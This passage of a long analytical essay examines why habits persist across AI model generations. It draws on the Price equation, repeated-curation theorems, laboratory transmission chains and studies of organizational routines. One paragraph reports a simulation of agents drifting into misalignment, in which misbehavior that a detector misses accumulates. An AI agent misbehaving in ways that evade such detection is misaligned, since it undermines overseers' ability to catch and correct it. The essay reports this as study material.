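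### Splitting change into selection and copying error

The four-run test can locate a carrier, but it doesn't explain how a habit spreads from a few outputs to 40% of them over several model generations. For that it helps to borrow an equation that George Price published in 1970 to describe evolution. Frank (2011), in *Natural selection. III. Selection versus transmission and the levels of selection*, uses it to divide any change in a trait's average into two parts:

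change in average z = Cov(f, z) / f̄ + E(f × Δz) / f̄

Here z is the trait, set to 1 for an output that shows the habit and 0 for one that doesn't, so its average is the habit's share of outputs. An output's fitness f is the number of copies it leaves in the next round, and f̄ is the average fitness. The covariance term is selection, and it is positive when outputs with the habit leave more copies than others. Δz is the difference in z between an output and its copy, and E denotes an average. The term containing E is copying error, which Frank calls transmission bias. If an editing program adds an offer of help to one in ten answers before they enter the training data, the habit spreads through copying error even if the grader scores answers the same with or without it.

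For a trait that is either present or absent, the effect of selection is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the share of outputs with the trait. Selection therefore has very little effect when a habit is rare and the most when half of all outputs show it. Frank also stresses that when selection happens at two levels, the level with more rounds tends to have the larger effect. In a development pipeline, a grader may score millions of outputs for every decision to release a model, so a release rule that counts slightly against a habit may not offset a grader that slightly favors it.

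The standard Price equation assumes that every descendant has an ancestor, which isn't true of training data that includes fresh human text. *Is information a selectable trait?* (2014) mentions an extension by Benjamin Kerr and Peter Godfrey-Smith that allows for immigration, and new text can be treated as immigration. *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning* (2025) applies the equation to learning algorithms as well as natural selection. The equation still only describes change, without identifying its cause. If answers with offers of help are longer, a grader that rewards only length will produce a positive covariance for those offers.

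### A worked illustration

All the numbers in this example are invented. A model shows a habit in a share p of its outputs. The developer pairs up the outputs, and a grader picks a winner from each pair. When only one output in a pair has the habit, the grader picks that one with probability w. The winners make up a fraction c of the next model's training data. The rest comes from elsewhere and shows the habit at rate b.

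Both outputs in a pair have the habit with probability p², and then the winner must have it too. Exactly one has it with probability 2p(1 − p), and that one wins with probability w. So

next p = c[p² + 2p(1 − p)w] + (1 − c)b

Let w = 0.7, c = 0.8 and b = 0.1%. In the reward model formula from earlier, w = 0.7 corresponds to a lead of about 0.85 points. The habit settles at 37.7%, where next p equals p. At that level, grading raises the share to 47.1% among the winners, and mixing in the outside data brings it back to 37.7%.

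Suppose the team now tries to remove the habit. It can clean one model until the habit disappears from that model's outputs, and leave the grader unchanged. It can make the grader neutral (w = 0.5) and keep using the data it has. Or it can both clean the model and make the grader neutral.

| Model generations after the repair | Clean model, same grader | Same data, neutral grader | Clean model, neutral grader |
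|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 37.7% | 0% |
| 10 | 0.35% | 4.1% | 0.09% |
| 20 | 1.4% | 0.5% | 0.10% |
| 30 | 4.4% | 0.15% | 0.10% |

Cleaning the model looks like a complete success at first. After ten model generations, which would take a little over a year at the pace of Google's Flash releases in mid-2026, a test of 500 answers would find the habit in about two. But the habit keeps growing and returns to half its old level at about the 47th generation. Using a neutral grader looks like a failure at first because the old outputs keep the habit in the training data. The habit becomes rarer with the neutral grader than with the cleaned model only at the 17th generation.

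A four-run test that ended after one model generation would therefore mislead the team about the long run. The habit's rate would be 0.02% in the cleaned model and 30% under the neutral grader, so the team would blame the old model's outputs and keep the existing grader.

The recursion has a threshold. When p is small, p² is negligible, and the equation becomes approximately

next p ≈ 2wc × p + (1 − c)b

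When a habit is rare, each model generation multiplies its frequency by 2wc, so it spreads if 2wc is greater than 1. With w = 0.7 and c = 0.8, 2wc is 1.12. If the team reduces c, the graded share of the data, from 0.8 to 0.7, 2wc falls to 0.98 and the habit settles at about 1.3% instead of 37.7%, even though the grader is unchanged. Frank discusses a related limit in biology, Manfred Eigen's error threshold, beyond which copying errors destroy information faster than selection can preserve it.

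The biased grader can only amplify a behavior that already occurs sometimes, so if b were exactly zero, a perfectly cleaned model would stay clean. In practice, the pretraining text probably contains a few examples of almost any behavior, so b is unlikely to be zero.

The example assumes that each model copies the habit at exactly the rate in its training data. If real models reproduce only a fraction k of that rate, the threshold becomes 2wck = 1, and with these numbers any k below about 0.89 would stop a rare habit from spreading. The example also assumes that the grader's preference never changes and that starting weights add nothing. Researchers would have to measure copying rates and grader biases to know whether a real habit would grow like this.

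### Theorems about repeated curation

The worked example is a simple case of a mathematical model by Ferbach and colleagues, in which people or graders repeatedly curate a model's outputs, choosing some of them to train the next model. They prove that a lineage trained only on its own curated outputs ends up producing only the highest-scoring outputs that the original model could produce. In the example, this happens when c = 1 and the habit goes to 100%.

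If each selected output comes from a very large pool, t rounds of curation have the same effect as reinforcement learning with a penalty of strength β = 1/t for moving away from the starting model. Twenty rounds that each change the model only slightly can therefore move it as far as one reinforcement learning run with a weak penalty. Adding real data in every round limits how far the model can move, but the average score still ends up above its starting point.

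Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Game*, add a second curator. An owner chooses which outputs the model learns from, and the public then chooses which of the new model's outputs to share and keep. Their analysis gives three outcomes:

- When the owner and the public have the same favorites, the model converges on those and loses everything else.
- When their favorites overlap, only the overlap survives. If the owner gives top marks to any short answer and the public to any friendly one, the model ends up giving short, friendly answers.
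- When their favorites don't overlap at all, the owner's favorites set the limits, and the public's choices decide among them.

They prove that when the owner's and the public's favorite answers differ, this kind of process can't meet three conditions at once. Full coverage requires that answers only the owner ranks highest and answers only the public ranks highest both keep some share forever. Symmetric influence means that swapping the two sets of preferences wouldn't change the result. Independence from the starting point means that any two initial models capable of producing every answer lead to the same result.

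In Falahati and colleagues' model, full coverage always fails, because either everything outside the overlap disappears or everything outside the owner's favorites does. The theorem, which they present as a choice about which condition to give up, therefore adds little to the three outcomes. In those outcomes, the final model keeps the first model's proportions among answers that tie for the highest score, which is more useful for explaining persistence. A turn of phrase that doesn't affect any grader's score can last indefinitely just because the first model used it.

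The owner's advantage may also depend on how the model combines the two stages. If both curators fully reweighted the training data and chose from large pools, their effects would multiply and the order wouldn't matter. An answer that both ranked second could then beat each side's favorite. An experiment with GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, doesn't settle this. The owner and the public wanted answers of different lengths, and the average length stabilized at around four words. The paper gives the owner's preferred range as one to three words in one place and three to four in another, and only the second includes four.

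The proofs assume that preferences never change and that each new model fits its curated data perfectly. They also assume that synthetic data eventually far outweighs the original data, so they don't cover a developer that adds plenty of human text each time. In the worked example, 20% outside data was enough to hold the habit at 38%.

*Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* (Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2026) shows that using several reward functions can prevent the collapse. Each time the developer selects an output, it picks one of two reward functions at random, the first with probability q. Under certain conditions, the model keeps producing outputs that score highly under each function, and the share of outputs that score highly under the first ends up close to q.

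The conditions are fairly demanding. The two sets of favorites must not overlap, the original model must produce some of each, and outputs outside both sets must lose share in every round. Each function must also score the other's favorites much lower than its own. Falahati and colleagues measure any failure of this last condition as leakage, κ, where 0 means none. With q = 0.5 and κ = 0.1 for both functions, the final share must be between 44% and 56%. With κ = 0.5, it could be anywhere from 0% to 100%.

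In one experiment, researchers repeatedly retrained an image model on outputs curated according to one or more preferences. They measured diversity as entropy across ten classes of picture, with a maximum of 2.30. Entropy was 0.03 with one preference, 1.10 with two equally likely preferences and 1.69 with five. But when two preferences had 30% and 70% chances of selection, entropy fell to 0.04. Outputs split 30–70 between two classes would have given 0.61, so the less common preference had almost no lasting influence.

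A developer that adds several reward signals into one total doesn't get this protection, because the total is itself a single reward function. The result also protects variety in general, including unwanted variety, so if one of the reward functions favors a habit, choosing among them at random will help preserve it.

Repeated selection can also fail to remove a behavior that graders dislike but can't always detect. Clymer, Westover and Khandelwal, in *Will AI systems drift into misalignment?*, simulated 10,000 agents that start out well behaved and each have some chance of going wrong. At every step they replaced the misbehaving agents that a detector could catch. Bad behavior built up among the rest, but more and more slowly, because agents that went wrong quickly were the most likely to be caught and replaced. How fast it built up depended heavily on how many stable agents there were at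 the start. Clymer and colleagues think the general hypothesis, that AI systems drift into misalignment even under selection against it, is probably false for current language model agents.

The theorems so far concern a single lineage, but developers also train on the outputs of other companies' models. In *When and How Human Curation Backfires*, Zhang, Wei and Zhang (2026) analyze two models that learn from each other. They find that increasing the share of human-curated data for one model can make it fit its users' preferences worse in the long run, which can't happen in the single-model theory. Their proofs require a loss function with a single lowest point, which neural networks generally don't have, but their experiments without this condition gave similar results.

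User preferences can also change in response to the model. Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, assume that users' taste shifts slightly toward the model's average output after every round. If the model trains only on outputs that users chose, an output with a large enough initial advantage becomes the only one the model produces, and users come to prefer it. If enough reference data enters every round, the model and its users reach the same final state regardless of where they started.

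Both guarantees apply only under narrow conditions. For clearly distinct categories, the proof of a takeover applies only when one category already accounts for at least 87.5% of outputs and users' taste is already close to it. The guarantee of a single final state limits synthetic data to about one example in ten billion when user choice is as sharp as in the experiments. Even if users had almost no preferences, the limit would be only about one in six.

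The experiments went well beyond these limits. When an image model trained only on chosen outputs, the share of airplanes in its output rose from about 10% to over 95% in twenty rounds if the simulated users initially preferred airplanes. Cats came to dominate if the users preferred cats. When 90% of the training data was real, the classes stayed close to even. But the users' preferences changed by only 1% per round and strongly favored the eventual dominant class from the start, so fixed preferences would probably have produced much the same result.

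If real users do adapt, the four-run test can miss the effect of that adaptation. The people who rate all four models may have spent a year getting used to the old one, and they could reward its habit in every run, including the run with new weights and a new procedure. A developer could check for this by asking people who have never used the old model to rate the same answers.

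## Laboratory experiments in which every participant is replaced

Since at least 1961, psychologists have studied what a group retains after its members leave. They often establish a habit in the first group, then replace its members one at a time. Other researchers use chains, in which each person sees only the work of one or a few predecessors. Both designs replace every participant but keep the instructions, equipment and pay the same.

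If the habit persists after the last original member has left, the newcomers may have learned it from their predecessors, or may have arrived at it by themselves because of how the task looks or how people tend to think. Not every experiment can separate these explanations.

### A planted exaggeration

A stationary point of light in a dark room seems to move. *Autokinetic Effect*, an encyclopedia entry, describes how the psychologist Muzafer Sherif used this illusion to study social norms. People who judged the movement alone each settled on their own range, anywhere from one to ten inches. People who judged it together converged on a shared estimate and kept to it when Sherif later tested them alone.

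Robert Jacobs and Donald Campbell (1961) built on this in *The perpetuation of an arbitrary tradition through several generations of a laboratory microculture*. They filled most of the places in a small group with confederates, people secretly working for the experimenters, who announced exaggerated estimates. The few real participants went along with them. Jacobs and Campbell then replaced the confederates with new participants, and later replaced those participants with others. According to *Cultural evolution in laboratory microsocieties*, by Baum, Richerson and colleagues, the estimates gradually shrank to the normal level, but they stayed exaggerated for several replacements after the last confederate had left.

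Jacobs and Campbell gave more weight to the decline. They concluded that social influence alone couldn't sustain an arbitrary tradition against "continuous spontaneous innovation in a natural direction", and that any belief that does persist, even a superstition, must have some value of its own. The second conclusion is much broader than the evidence. Each newcomer could see the light, and what they saw pulled their estimates back toward normal, but people can't check many of their beliefs against observation every few minutes.

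Karl Weick and David Gilfillan (1971) followed this up in *Fate of arbitrary traditions in a laboratory microculture* by planting strategies for solving a task. According to Caldwell and Eve (2014) in *Persistence of Contrasting Traditions in Cultural Evolution*, participants passed on an effective strategy faithfully over several generations but quickly dropped a more complicated one. This fits Jacobs and Campbell's view, since people had a reason to abandon the complicated strategy every time they used it.

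Baum and colleagues let groups form their own traditions instead of planting one. Groups of four students chose together between a red anagram, which paid each student 10 cents, and a blue one, which paid each 25 cents but was followed by a time-out. Every 12 minutes a newcomer replaced the longest-serving member, for 10 to 15 generations. An anagram took about a minute to solve, so choosing red earned each student roughly 10 cents a minute. Choosing blue earned about 12.5 cents a minute with a one-minute time-out, 8.3 with a two-minute time-out and 6.3 with a three-minute time-out.

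With the three-minute time-out, all six groups strongly preferred red by the fourth generation. With two minutes, most groups came to prefer red, though two of them later shifted far toward blue. With one minute, when blue was slightly better, groups preferred it only weakly and their preference kept changing. Solving times varied so much that the smaller differences in pay were hard to notice. Groups therefore corrected themselves reliably only when the wrong choice lost them a lot of pay.

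### Why planted habits fade

Some simple arithmetic shows why replacement tends to wear a habit down. Suppose each newcomer hears one estimate and answers with a compromise between that and what they would have said alone:

next estimate = s × estimate heard + (1 − s) × own estimate

Here s is the weight, between 0 and 1, that each newcomer gives to other people's answers. Suppose the confederate says 16 inches and everyone else would say 4 if left alone (all these numbers are invented). With s = 0.7, the fifth newcomer says about 6 inches and the tenth about 4.3. With s = 0.9, the fifth says about 11 and the tenth about 8. As long as s is below 1, the answers eventually settle at what the newcomers would have said alone, whatever the starting value.

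A planted habit can thus last a long time if s is close to 1, which is likely when people can't judge for themselves or when the advice has some official standing. A habit can also last because newcomers already lean toward it, in which case s hardly matters and the habit could survive even without copying. The formula leaves out what real participants learn from their own results during the task.

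### Judgments that come with an office

Lynne Zucker's *The Role of Institutionalization in Cultural Persistence* (1977) tested how official standing affects how well people pass on a judgment. Participants received the same kind of judgment from another individual, from a fellow member of an organization, or from someone who held an office in the organization. They passed it on more faithfully in the two organizational conditions.

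Zucker (1987), in *Institutional Theories of Organization*, explains this by saying that people treat some practices as facts about the world, independent of who carries them out. Newcomers pick up such practices easily, keep them without asking for reasons and resist changing them. On this account, nobody needs to enforce them. Zucker argues that punishing people for departing from a practice tends to weaken it, because punishment implies that they can see an attractive alternative.

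Her review also lists competing interpretations of this kind of evidence, one of which is that people differ in how much they know. Participants may reasonably guess that an officeholder is better informed and defer for that reason, which has little to do with taking the practice for granted. Telling newcomers that the officeholder has no special knowledge would help distinguish the two explanations, because deference based on information should then disappear.

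Something similar could happen among a developer's staff. A number from the company's official safety benchmark probably gets less scrutiny than the same number in a colleague's spreadsheet, even if the same person wrote both tests. But little research shows how strong the effect is in a working company. Tolbert and Zucker (1994), in *Institutional Analyses of Organizations*, complain that most organizational researchers had not adopted the approach of the 1977 experiment, perhaps because it used small groups. Those researchers treated a structure as either institutionalized or not, and largely neglected how institutionalized it was.

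People may also go along with a group because they want its approval. Colman's 1968 University of Cape Town thesis, *Personality and Attitude Change Through Normative Pressure*, applied the replacement method to racial attitudes in South Africa. Some of the 226 participants worked alone and wrote answers to questions about their attitudes toward Africans. Others answered aloud in groups where the confederates all expressed favorable attitudes or all expressed unfavorable ones, and Colman then replaced the confederates one at a time with ordinary participants. He reports extreme changes in attitude and concludes that he reproduced in the laboratory how such norms perpetuate themselves.

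Colman's explanation is that an opinion tells listeners something about the speaker. They learn most from an unusual opinion on a subject that matters to them, so a speaker who wants to be liked risks most by voicing one. He expected such attitudes to resist argument but to change readily with the speaker's company. A group can therefore maintain a norm through its members' wish to be liked. A chain of photographs or written notes has no equivalent, because the predecessor never learns what the newcomer did.

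### When people can't tell what will pay

Caldwell and Eve removed most of the social pressure. They divided a hundred people into twenty chains of five and asked each person to build the tallest tower they could from dry spaghetti and modeling clay. Each builder studied photographs of two earlier towers for three minutes, without meeting the people who had made them, and then had seven minutes to build. Each builder earned £1 plus 50 pence for every 10 centimeters of height.

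The experimenters built the first two towers in each chain. Half the chains started with a "cubic" design on a square base, and half with a "tripod" design on a triangular one. The first participant saw both of the experimenters' towers, the second saw one, and later participants saw only towers built by other participants.

Caldwell and Eve also varied what builders believed about their pay. In half the chains, they told builders that the tower would go through five minutes of structural tests before anyone measured it, and that a collapse would cost them money. The experimenter actually just sat beside the tower for five minutes without touching it, so the real payoffs were the same in both conditions.

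People who expected the tests copied more. Their towers shared an average of 2.41 features, out of a possible four, with each tower they had seen, compared with 1.77 for the others. The last three builders in each chain had never seen a planted tower. In chains where people expected the tests, these builders' towers still resembled the planted design more than the alternative, but in the other chains the resemblance had dropped to chance level.

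Caldwell and Eve describe this as a slower rate of cultural change, which may be slightly too strong. The conditions already differed in the first two builders, and the later decline was not significantly slower when people expected tests. Averaged over the two designs, the match to the planted tower fell from 2.69 features to 2.19 in the chains that expected tests and from 1.90 to 1.25 in the other chains. The experiment shows that uncertainty makes people copy more closely, so more of the original remains after a few generations. Caldwell and Eve expected the planted designs to disappear within another few generations in both conditions.

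The main analysis excludes two of the twenty chains. These were run behind a makeshift screen at a science center, where the story about structural tests was harder to believe. Including them doesn't change which results are significant.

The cubic design was clearly worse. Chains that started with it built towers averaging 39 centimeters, against 54 for the tripod chains, and participants in the cubic chains who copied the design more closely built lower towers. They still copied it about as well as others copied the tripod. A participant who sees only cubic towers cannot know that a tripod would do better. Similarly, a developer whose candidates all come from the same procedure cannot know from them that another procedure would produce better ones.

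### Useless clicks

Feedback can also mislead people by arriving at the wrong moment. In *Behavior and illusions*, Benvenuti, de Toledo and colleagues (2018) showed participants a colored rectangle on a computer screen. Points arrived at irregular intervals when the rectangle was one color, whatever the participant did, and never arrived when it was another. Clicking on the rectangle had no effect in either case.

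Ten people worked alone for three sessions, and most slowly learned that clicking was useless. Individuals varied a great deal, but eight of the ten clicked less in the third session than in the first. Their average rating of how much control they had over the points, on a scale from 0 to 10, fell from 4.6 after the first session to 2.3 after the third.

The other 28 people worked in four chains. The first person in each was a confederate who clicked only while the rectangle was the color that earned points. Each later participant watched one person do the task before taking over. In the two chains where the same color always earned points, eleven of the twelve participants clicked only during that color, as the confederate had. People working alone clicked about equally often during both colors. In the two chains where the color that earned points switched at every replacement, participants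 clicked during both.

The result supports Benvenuti and colleagues' expectation that social learning would help maintain superstitious behavior, though four chains are very few. Each person in a chain did the task for only one session of three to six minutes, while the solitary workers did three sessions. With three sessions, many people in the chains would probably have begun to notice that the clicks did nothing. Experiments that use this method can therefore keep a useless habit going by replacing people just before they learn that it has no effect.

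### A wasteful solution that people like

In the experiments described so far, researchers or their confederates introduced the habit, or pay determined the outcome. Saral, Singh and colleagues studied a bad solution that people invent on their own in *Cognitive appeal promotes the persistence of inefficient solutions*, published in *Nature Communications* in September 2026. Their experiment is the largest of these, with 480 participants in forty chains, each made up of four generations of three people.

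The task was to feed nine plants in a virtual field. Blue nutrients cost 2 units each, yellow 6 and red 10, and a participant could use up to sixteen. The score on each trial was

72 + (a random number from 60 to 100) × (number of plants fed) − (cost of nutrients)

Neither the color of the nutrient nor a second helping made any difference, so the best solution was to give each plant one blue nutrient, at a cost of 18. Participants knew that luck affected their scores, but they had to work out the other rules themselves.

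Each participant had six trials and then wrote a piece of advice. From the second generation on, participants first saw the advice and final scores of the three people before them, and chose one of these people to learn from. They could then see that person's solution throughout the task.

The plants were gray in half the chains and colored in the other half. The colors also made no difference to the score, but they suggested an attractive strategy of feeding the red plant red, the blue plant blue, and the purple plants a mixture of the two. For this field, matching every plant takes 98 units, about five times as many as the best solution.

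| | Gray plants | Colored plants |
|---|---|---|
| Change in score per generation | +17.2 | +2.7 (not significant) |
| Change in cost per generation | −5.5 | +1.6 (not significant) |
| Newcomers who chose the top scorer to learn from | 72% | 78% |
| Different solutions per person in six trials | 5.4 | 4.6 |
| Most common solution, as a share of those passed on | about 3% | 16% |

Scores rose across generations with gray plants and stayed about level with colored ones. The difference between the two trends is barely significant, with a 95% confidence interval of 1 to 28 points per generation. The evidence on cost is much stronger, and cost measures the wasteful habit more directly.

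Saral and colleagues had predicted that people with colored plants would pay less attention to scores when choosing whom to learn from, but both groups mostly chose the top scorer, and the small difference between them was not significant. The wasteful solution survived even though people were trying to copy successful participants.

Their explanation is that color matching narrowed the search. Participants with colored plants tried fewer and more similar solutions, and kept recommending the match in their advice. Choosing the best of three predecessors doesn't help much when all three have done nearly the same thing. The Price equation predicts the same, since selection has little variation to act on when nearly every copy has the trait. However, the analyses of exploration were not among the study's original predictions, so this explanation is less secure than the main result.

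Random noise in the scores also made it hard to tell which solution was better. Feeding all nine plants could bring anywhere from 540 to 900 points before costs, while the best solution was worth only 80 points more than color matching. By the study's formula, a person using the best solution would outscore a color matcher on a single trial only about 70% of the time. People with gray plants faced the same noise and still improved, so noise can't explain the difference between the conditions. But it probably made the wasteful solution harder to replace once most people were using it. In an earlier version of the experiment, where newcomers couldn't see their predecessors' scores, neither condition improved significantly.

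Advice from the previous generation surely helped people match colors, but it doesn't fully explain why they did. Solutions with colored plants were also more alike between chains, and people in different chains had no contact with each other, so they must have been reinventing the match because it looked right. Exact copying was also rare. On their first trial, only 18% of newcomers with colored plants used the solution they had inherited.

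Replacing the participants or telling them to copy the top scorer could hardly have ended this habit, because the experiment already replaced them and they mostly copied the top scorer anyway. The chains that improved differed from those that didn't in the color of the plants. A comparable case in AI development is a chatbot habit that each new group of raters likes at first sight. The habit would persist even if developers hired new raters or promoted the candidate model that raters score highest.

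It also casts doubt on Jacobs and Campbell's broader conclusion that lasting beliefs must have some value, because color matching persisted even though it had no value for the task. One could say that its appeal was its value, but then the conclusion becomes very hard to test.

### From strangers to companies and models

These chains are short, and most of their members spent well under an hour on the task. Four or five generations are enough to show that a habit is fading, but too few to tell whether it would vanish or level off at a low rate. The colored-plant chains might also have improved if they had run for twenty generations. Even with gray plants, the average score was still well below the 774 points that the best solution earns on average.

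The participants were also strangers with little at stake. Nobody in a spaghetti chain could lose a job for building a tripod or had spent years defending the cubic design. An experiment by Chester Insko and colleagues (1983), which Baum and colleagues describe, came somewhat closer to working life. Three groups of four people made and traded origami, with one group holding more power than the other two. About every 20 minutes, a newcomer replaced a member of each group. The experienced members went on instructing newcomers, and production rose over the generations. Still, a company has contracts, managers and archives, which could preserve a habit for much longer than a chain of volunteers would.

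The largest difference between these experiments and model training is in how newcomers learn. A person who looks at a photograph of a tower decides how much of it to copy, and copies more when unsure about the pay. For a language model, the developer sets the equivalent of s through the choice of data and the length of training, so neither uncertainty about payoffs nor the standing of an office should affect how closely the model copies its training examples. They could still affect the staff who decide which grader to trust and which candidate to promote.

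Successive models may also resemble each other more than two strangers do, because they learn from much of the same text. When a behavior returns, a later model may therefore have reinvented it rather than inherited it. Caldwell and Eve told these apart by planting two different designs and checking whether later towers resembled the one from their own chain. Researchers can do the same with language models by starting otherwise identical chains with opposite habits, though the planted habits may also decay. If the chains stay different, the models are inheriting something. If they all drift toward the same habit, it probably comes from something the chains have in common, such as the base model or the grader.

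## Field studies of routines in working organizations

Most field studies of routines cover one organization or a handful. Researchers tend to choose places where something interesting is happening and managers will let them in. Such cases can show that a mechanism operates outside the laboratory, but not how common it is. Research on law firms and franchises has used larger samples, though researchers usually see less of the work itself when the sample is large.

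### A camp that starts again every summer

Many summer camps must replace more than 40% of their seasonal staff each year, according to *Motivations and Barriers for Seasonal Camp Employment* (2020). At that rate, if everyone is equally likely to leave, fewer than 8% of one summer's staff will remain after five years.

Birnholtz, Cohen and Hoch (2007), in *Organizational Character*, used case materials from Camp Poplar Grove, a children's camp, to ask how an organization can remain the same over time. The camp is dormant for many months, then reopens with many new staff. Returning customers still recognize it, though it is never quite the same as the year before.

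Birnholtz and colleagues explain this by comparing an organization to a person. We recognize people by their character, which is made up of habits that fit together. Birnholtz and colleagues argue that a camp also has a character, made up of its members' tendencies to act in certain ways, which have adapted to one another. Suppose the kitchen serves lunch only when every table is quiet, and the counselors quiet the tables with a song. A new counselor will soon learn the song because lunch depends on it. The song would also be hard to get rid of, because anyone who dropped it would have to find another way to get lunch served.

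The case can't show which carrier matters most. Many of the staff were new, but returning staff could teach them, and so could campers, since a child in a fourth summer may know the camp better than a counselor in a first. The buildings and daily timetable presumably stay much the same too. Recognition is also a fairly loose standard, because a family might recognize a camp by its lake. Finally, researchers studying how camps keep their character would be unlikely to choose one that had lost it over a winter.

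### Inequality passed on to new firms

Organizations can also pass on patterns that few people would defend. In *Organizational Genealogies and the Persistence of Gender Inequality*, Phillips (2005) studied Silicon Valley law firms, many of them founded by lawyers who had left an older firm in the area. Phillips asked whether a woman's chances of promotion in the new firm depended on the history of the old one. In these firms, associates usually joined straight from law school and worked under the partners, who owned the firm. After some years, an associate either became a partner or had to leave.

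Phillips traced lawyers through annual directories and studied the 421 Silicon Valley law firms founded from 1963 on, because no firm in the area had a woman associate before then. Of these firms, 134 were offshoots of another firm in the area. Phillips followed each firm until it had its first woman partner or the data ended in 1996. For each offshoot, Phillips also calculated how much of the parent firm's life, up to when the offshoot's founder left, had included at least one woman partner, and how much had included at least one woman associate.

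This separates the parent firm's history from the founder's own experience. Suppose a parent firm is 20 years old when the founder leaves, and its only woman partner held the position from year 5 to year 10. If the founder arrived in year 15, the two never worked together. The parent scores 25% for its history of women partners, while the founder scores zero for contact with them. In about a quarter of the sample, the parent had women partners before the founder arrived, but the founder never worked with one.

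New firms were more likely to make a woman a partner if the parent had had women partners for more of its history, and less likely if it had had women associates for more of its history. The chances were lowest when the parent had long employed women as associates without ever promoting one, lower even than when it had employed no women at all. Perhaps a firm that never promotes its women has years to settle into a way of working that keeps them junior.

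The founder's own years alongside women partners made no detectable difference. They did seem to matter in the 100 firms founded only by men, but Phillips is cautious about this because the statistical models had trouble converging on so few cases.

Phillips estimates that founders who had been associates reproduced the parent firm's pattern about three times as strongly as founders who had been partners. Associates had usually worked in only one firm and had seen little of its management. They also had fewer clients to take with them, so looking like an established firm was more useful to them. Partners often left because they disagreed with how the firm operated. Craig Johnson, a key partner at Wilson Sonsini, the area's leading firm, helped start the Venture Law Group partly to organize work, promotion and profit-sharing differently. But according to press accounts, clients noticed no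 change in how the new firm dealt with them. Founders who set out to break with their old firm may still keep the practices they didn't object to.

Founders can reproduce inequality without wanting it. New law firms often fail, so Phillips expects founders to choose routines that will help the firm survive and to think much less about when they will first promote a woman. Some of the routines they copy may even look progressive. Suppose a firm offers generous parental leave but requires 14,000 billed hours over seven years for promotion to partner. An associate who bills 2,000 hours a year but takes a year's leave in total will reach only 12,000. Neither policy refers to the other, so a founder could copy both without noticing their combined effect. Phillips cites earlier research in which the most family-friendly firms had the worst record of promoting women to partner.

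However, Phillips inferred that routines were the carrier without observing any being copied. The study tested this indirectly using the number of associates per partner, which reflects much of how a law firm organizes its work. If routines carry the pattern, offshoots that organize work differently from the parent should resemble it less in whom they promote. The benefit from a history of women partners was smaller in those offshoots, as expected. For the harm from a history of women associates, the difference was not statistically significant, so the evidence that routines were the carrier is weaker for this unwanted effect than for the benefit.

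Lawyers might also have chosen their first firm to suit views they already held. Phillips found signs of this, as founders who had joined a firm with more women partners were more likely to promote women later. The parent firm's longer history still made a difference after Phillips controlled for this and for the new firm's size, growth, location and areas of practice.

The sample is large for research on routines, but promotions of women were rare. Only 18 of the 134 offshoots had a woman partner by 1996, and the main model estimates 30 quantities from those 18 events. A common rule of thumb is to have about ten events per quantity. Taken literally, the results mean that offshoots whose parent had women partners for half its history first promoted a woman at about 86 times the rate of offshoots whose parent never had any. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 7 to more than 1,000.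 The direction of the effect is therefore much more believable than its size.

Phillips also compared the offshoots with firms that had no parent in the area, which raises the number of events to about 51. As a group, offshoots were no more or less likely than those firms to promote women. Differences appeared only when Phillips sorted the offshoots by their parents' history. Compared with firms without a parent, offshoots were more likely to promote women if their parents had had women partners, less likely if their parents had long had women associates, and about as likely if their parents had employed no women. A developer who compares models built on inherited pipelines with models built on new ones could likewise miss an effect if some inherited pipelines encourage a habit and others suppress it.

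### Copying a template without understanding it

Franchise chains deliberately copy new outlets from a template, which may cover the products, the shop layout and the way staff serve customers. Many managers believe that each outlet should adapt the template to its surroundings, while some researchers have argued that an exact copy does better. Winter, Szulanski and colleagues (2012) tested these views in *Reproducing Knowledge* by examining how departures from the template affected survival in a large sample of franchise outlets followed over time. The paper's subtitle links "inaccurate replication and failure", and *The Exploration Phase of Replication Strategies* cites it among studies that treat such departures as inappropriate adaptation to local conditions.

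An invented example shows why exact copying can be the better choice. Suppose a template has 20 features: 12 help the business, 3 harm it and 5 make no difference. The owner of a new outlet can't tell which are which, so dropping one at random is four times as likely to remove a helpful feature as a harmful one. It makes sense to copy everything, but doing so guarantees that all three harmful features reach every outlet.

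Exact copying also removes the evidence that would expose harmful features, just as Caldwell and Eve's builders couldn't learn from cubic towers that a tripod would do better. A chain whose outlets all use the same awkward checkout procedure could try a different one in a few of them, but only if someone first suspects that the procedure is a problem.

Competition won't necessarily remove these features either. An outlet that does well for other reasons can keep them, as in Hannan and Freeman's account of inertia, and a law firm could prosper for decades without promoting a woman.

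A link between departures and failure doesn't prove that the departures caused the failures. *The Exploration Phase of Replication Strategies* mentions two other explanations for why outlets depart from a template. Their routines may drift without anyone paying attention, or the departures may be a side effect of attempts to pass on knowledge. Owners who are already losing money may also be more willing to experiment, in which case the departures would be a symptom of trouble. Following outlets over time shows whether a departure came before the closure, but even an earlier departure may be a response to trouble the owner saw coming.

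The argument for exact copying depends on starting with a good template. Chains mostly copy outlets that have done well, and AI developers likewise reuse the pipeline behind a successful model. A team without the resources to test each step separately has good reason to keep every step, including any that produce unwanted behavior.

### Newspapers that moved money but kept their habits

Copying explains how a routine spreads to new places, but a routine can also persist in one place while everything around it changes. Clark Gilbert's influential 2005 study of how newspapers responded to digital media distinguished two kinds of inertia. *Overcoming organizational inertia when a paradigm change is necessary*, a summary by the European business school ESCP, defines resource rigidity as a failure to change what the organization invests in, and routine rigidity as a failure to change the processes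 that use those investments.

In Gilbert's account, managers invest in a new technology only when they see it as a threat, but feeling threatened also makes them hold on to their existing routines more tightly. Worried managers at a newspaper, for example, could spend heavily on a website and then have its new staff post the next day's printed stories at the usual print deadline. Gilbert's remedy was to set up a separate unit whose managers could treat the new technology as an opportunity, because the parent company's managers, feeling threatened, had already committed the money.

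Psychologists have long disagreed about whether people under threat fall back on familiar behavior or take larger risks to avoid a loss. If Gilbert's distinction is right, a company can do both, taking risks with its money while its daily work becomes more rigid.

König, Graf-Vlachy and Schöberl (2021), in *Opportunity/Threat Perception and Inertia in Response to Discontinuous Change*, tried to replicate the study with long-run data on German book retailers and European mobile phone companies. They found that the theory didn't fit all the cases, and concluded that "threat" had combined two separate things, whether managers expect a gain or a loss and how much control they think they have over what happens.

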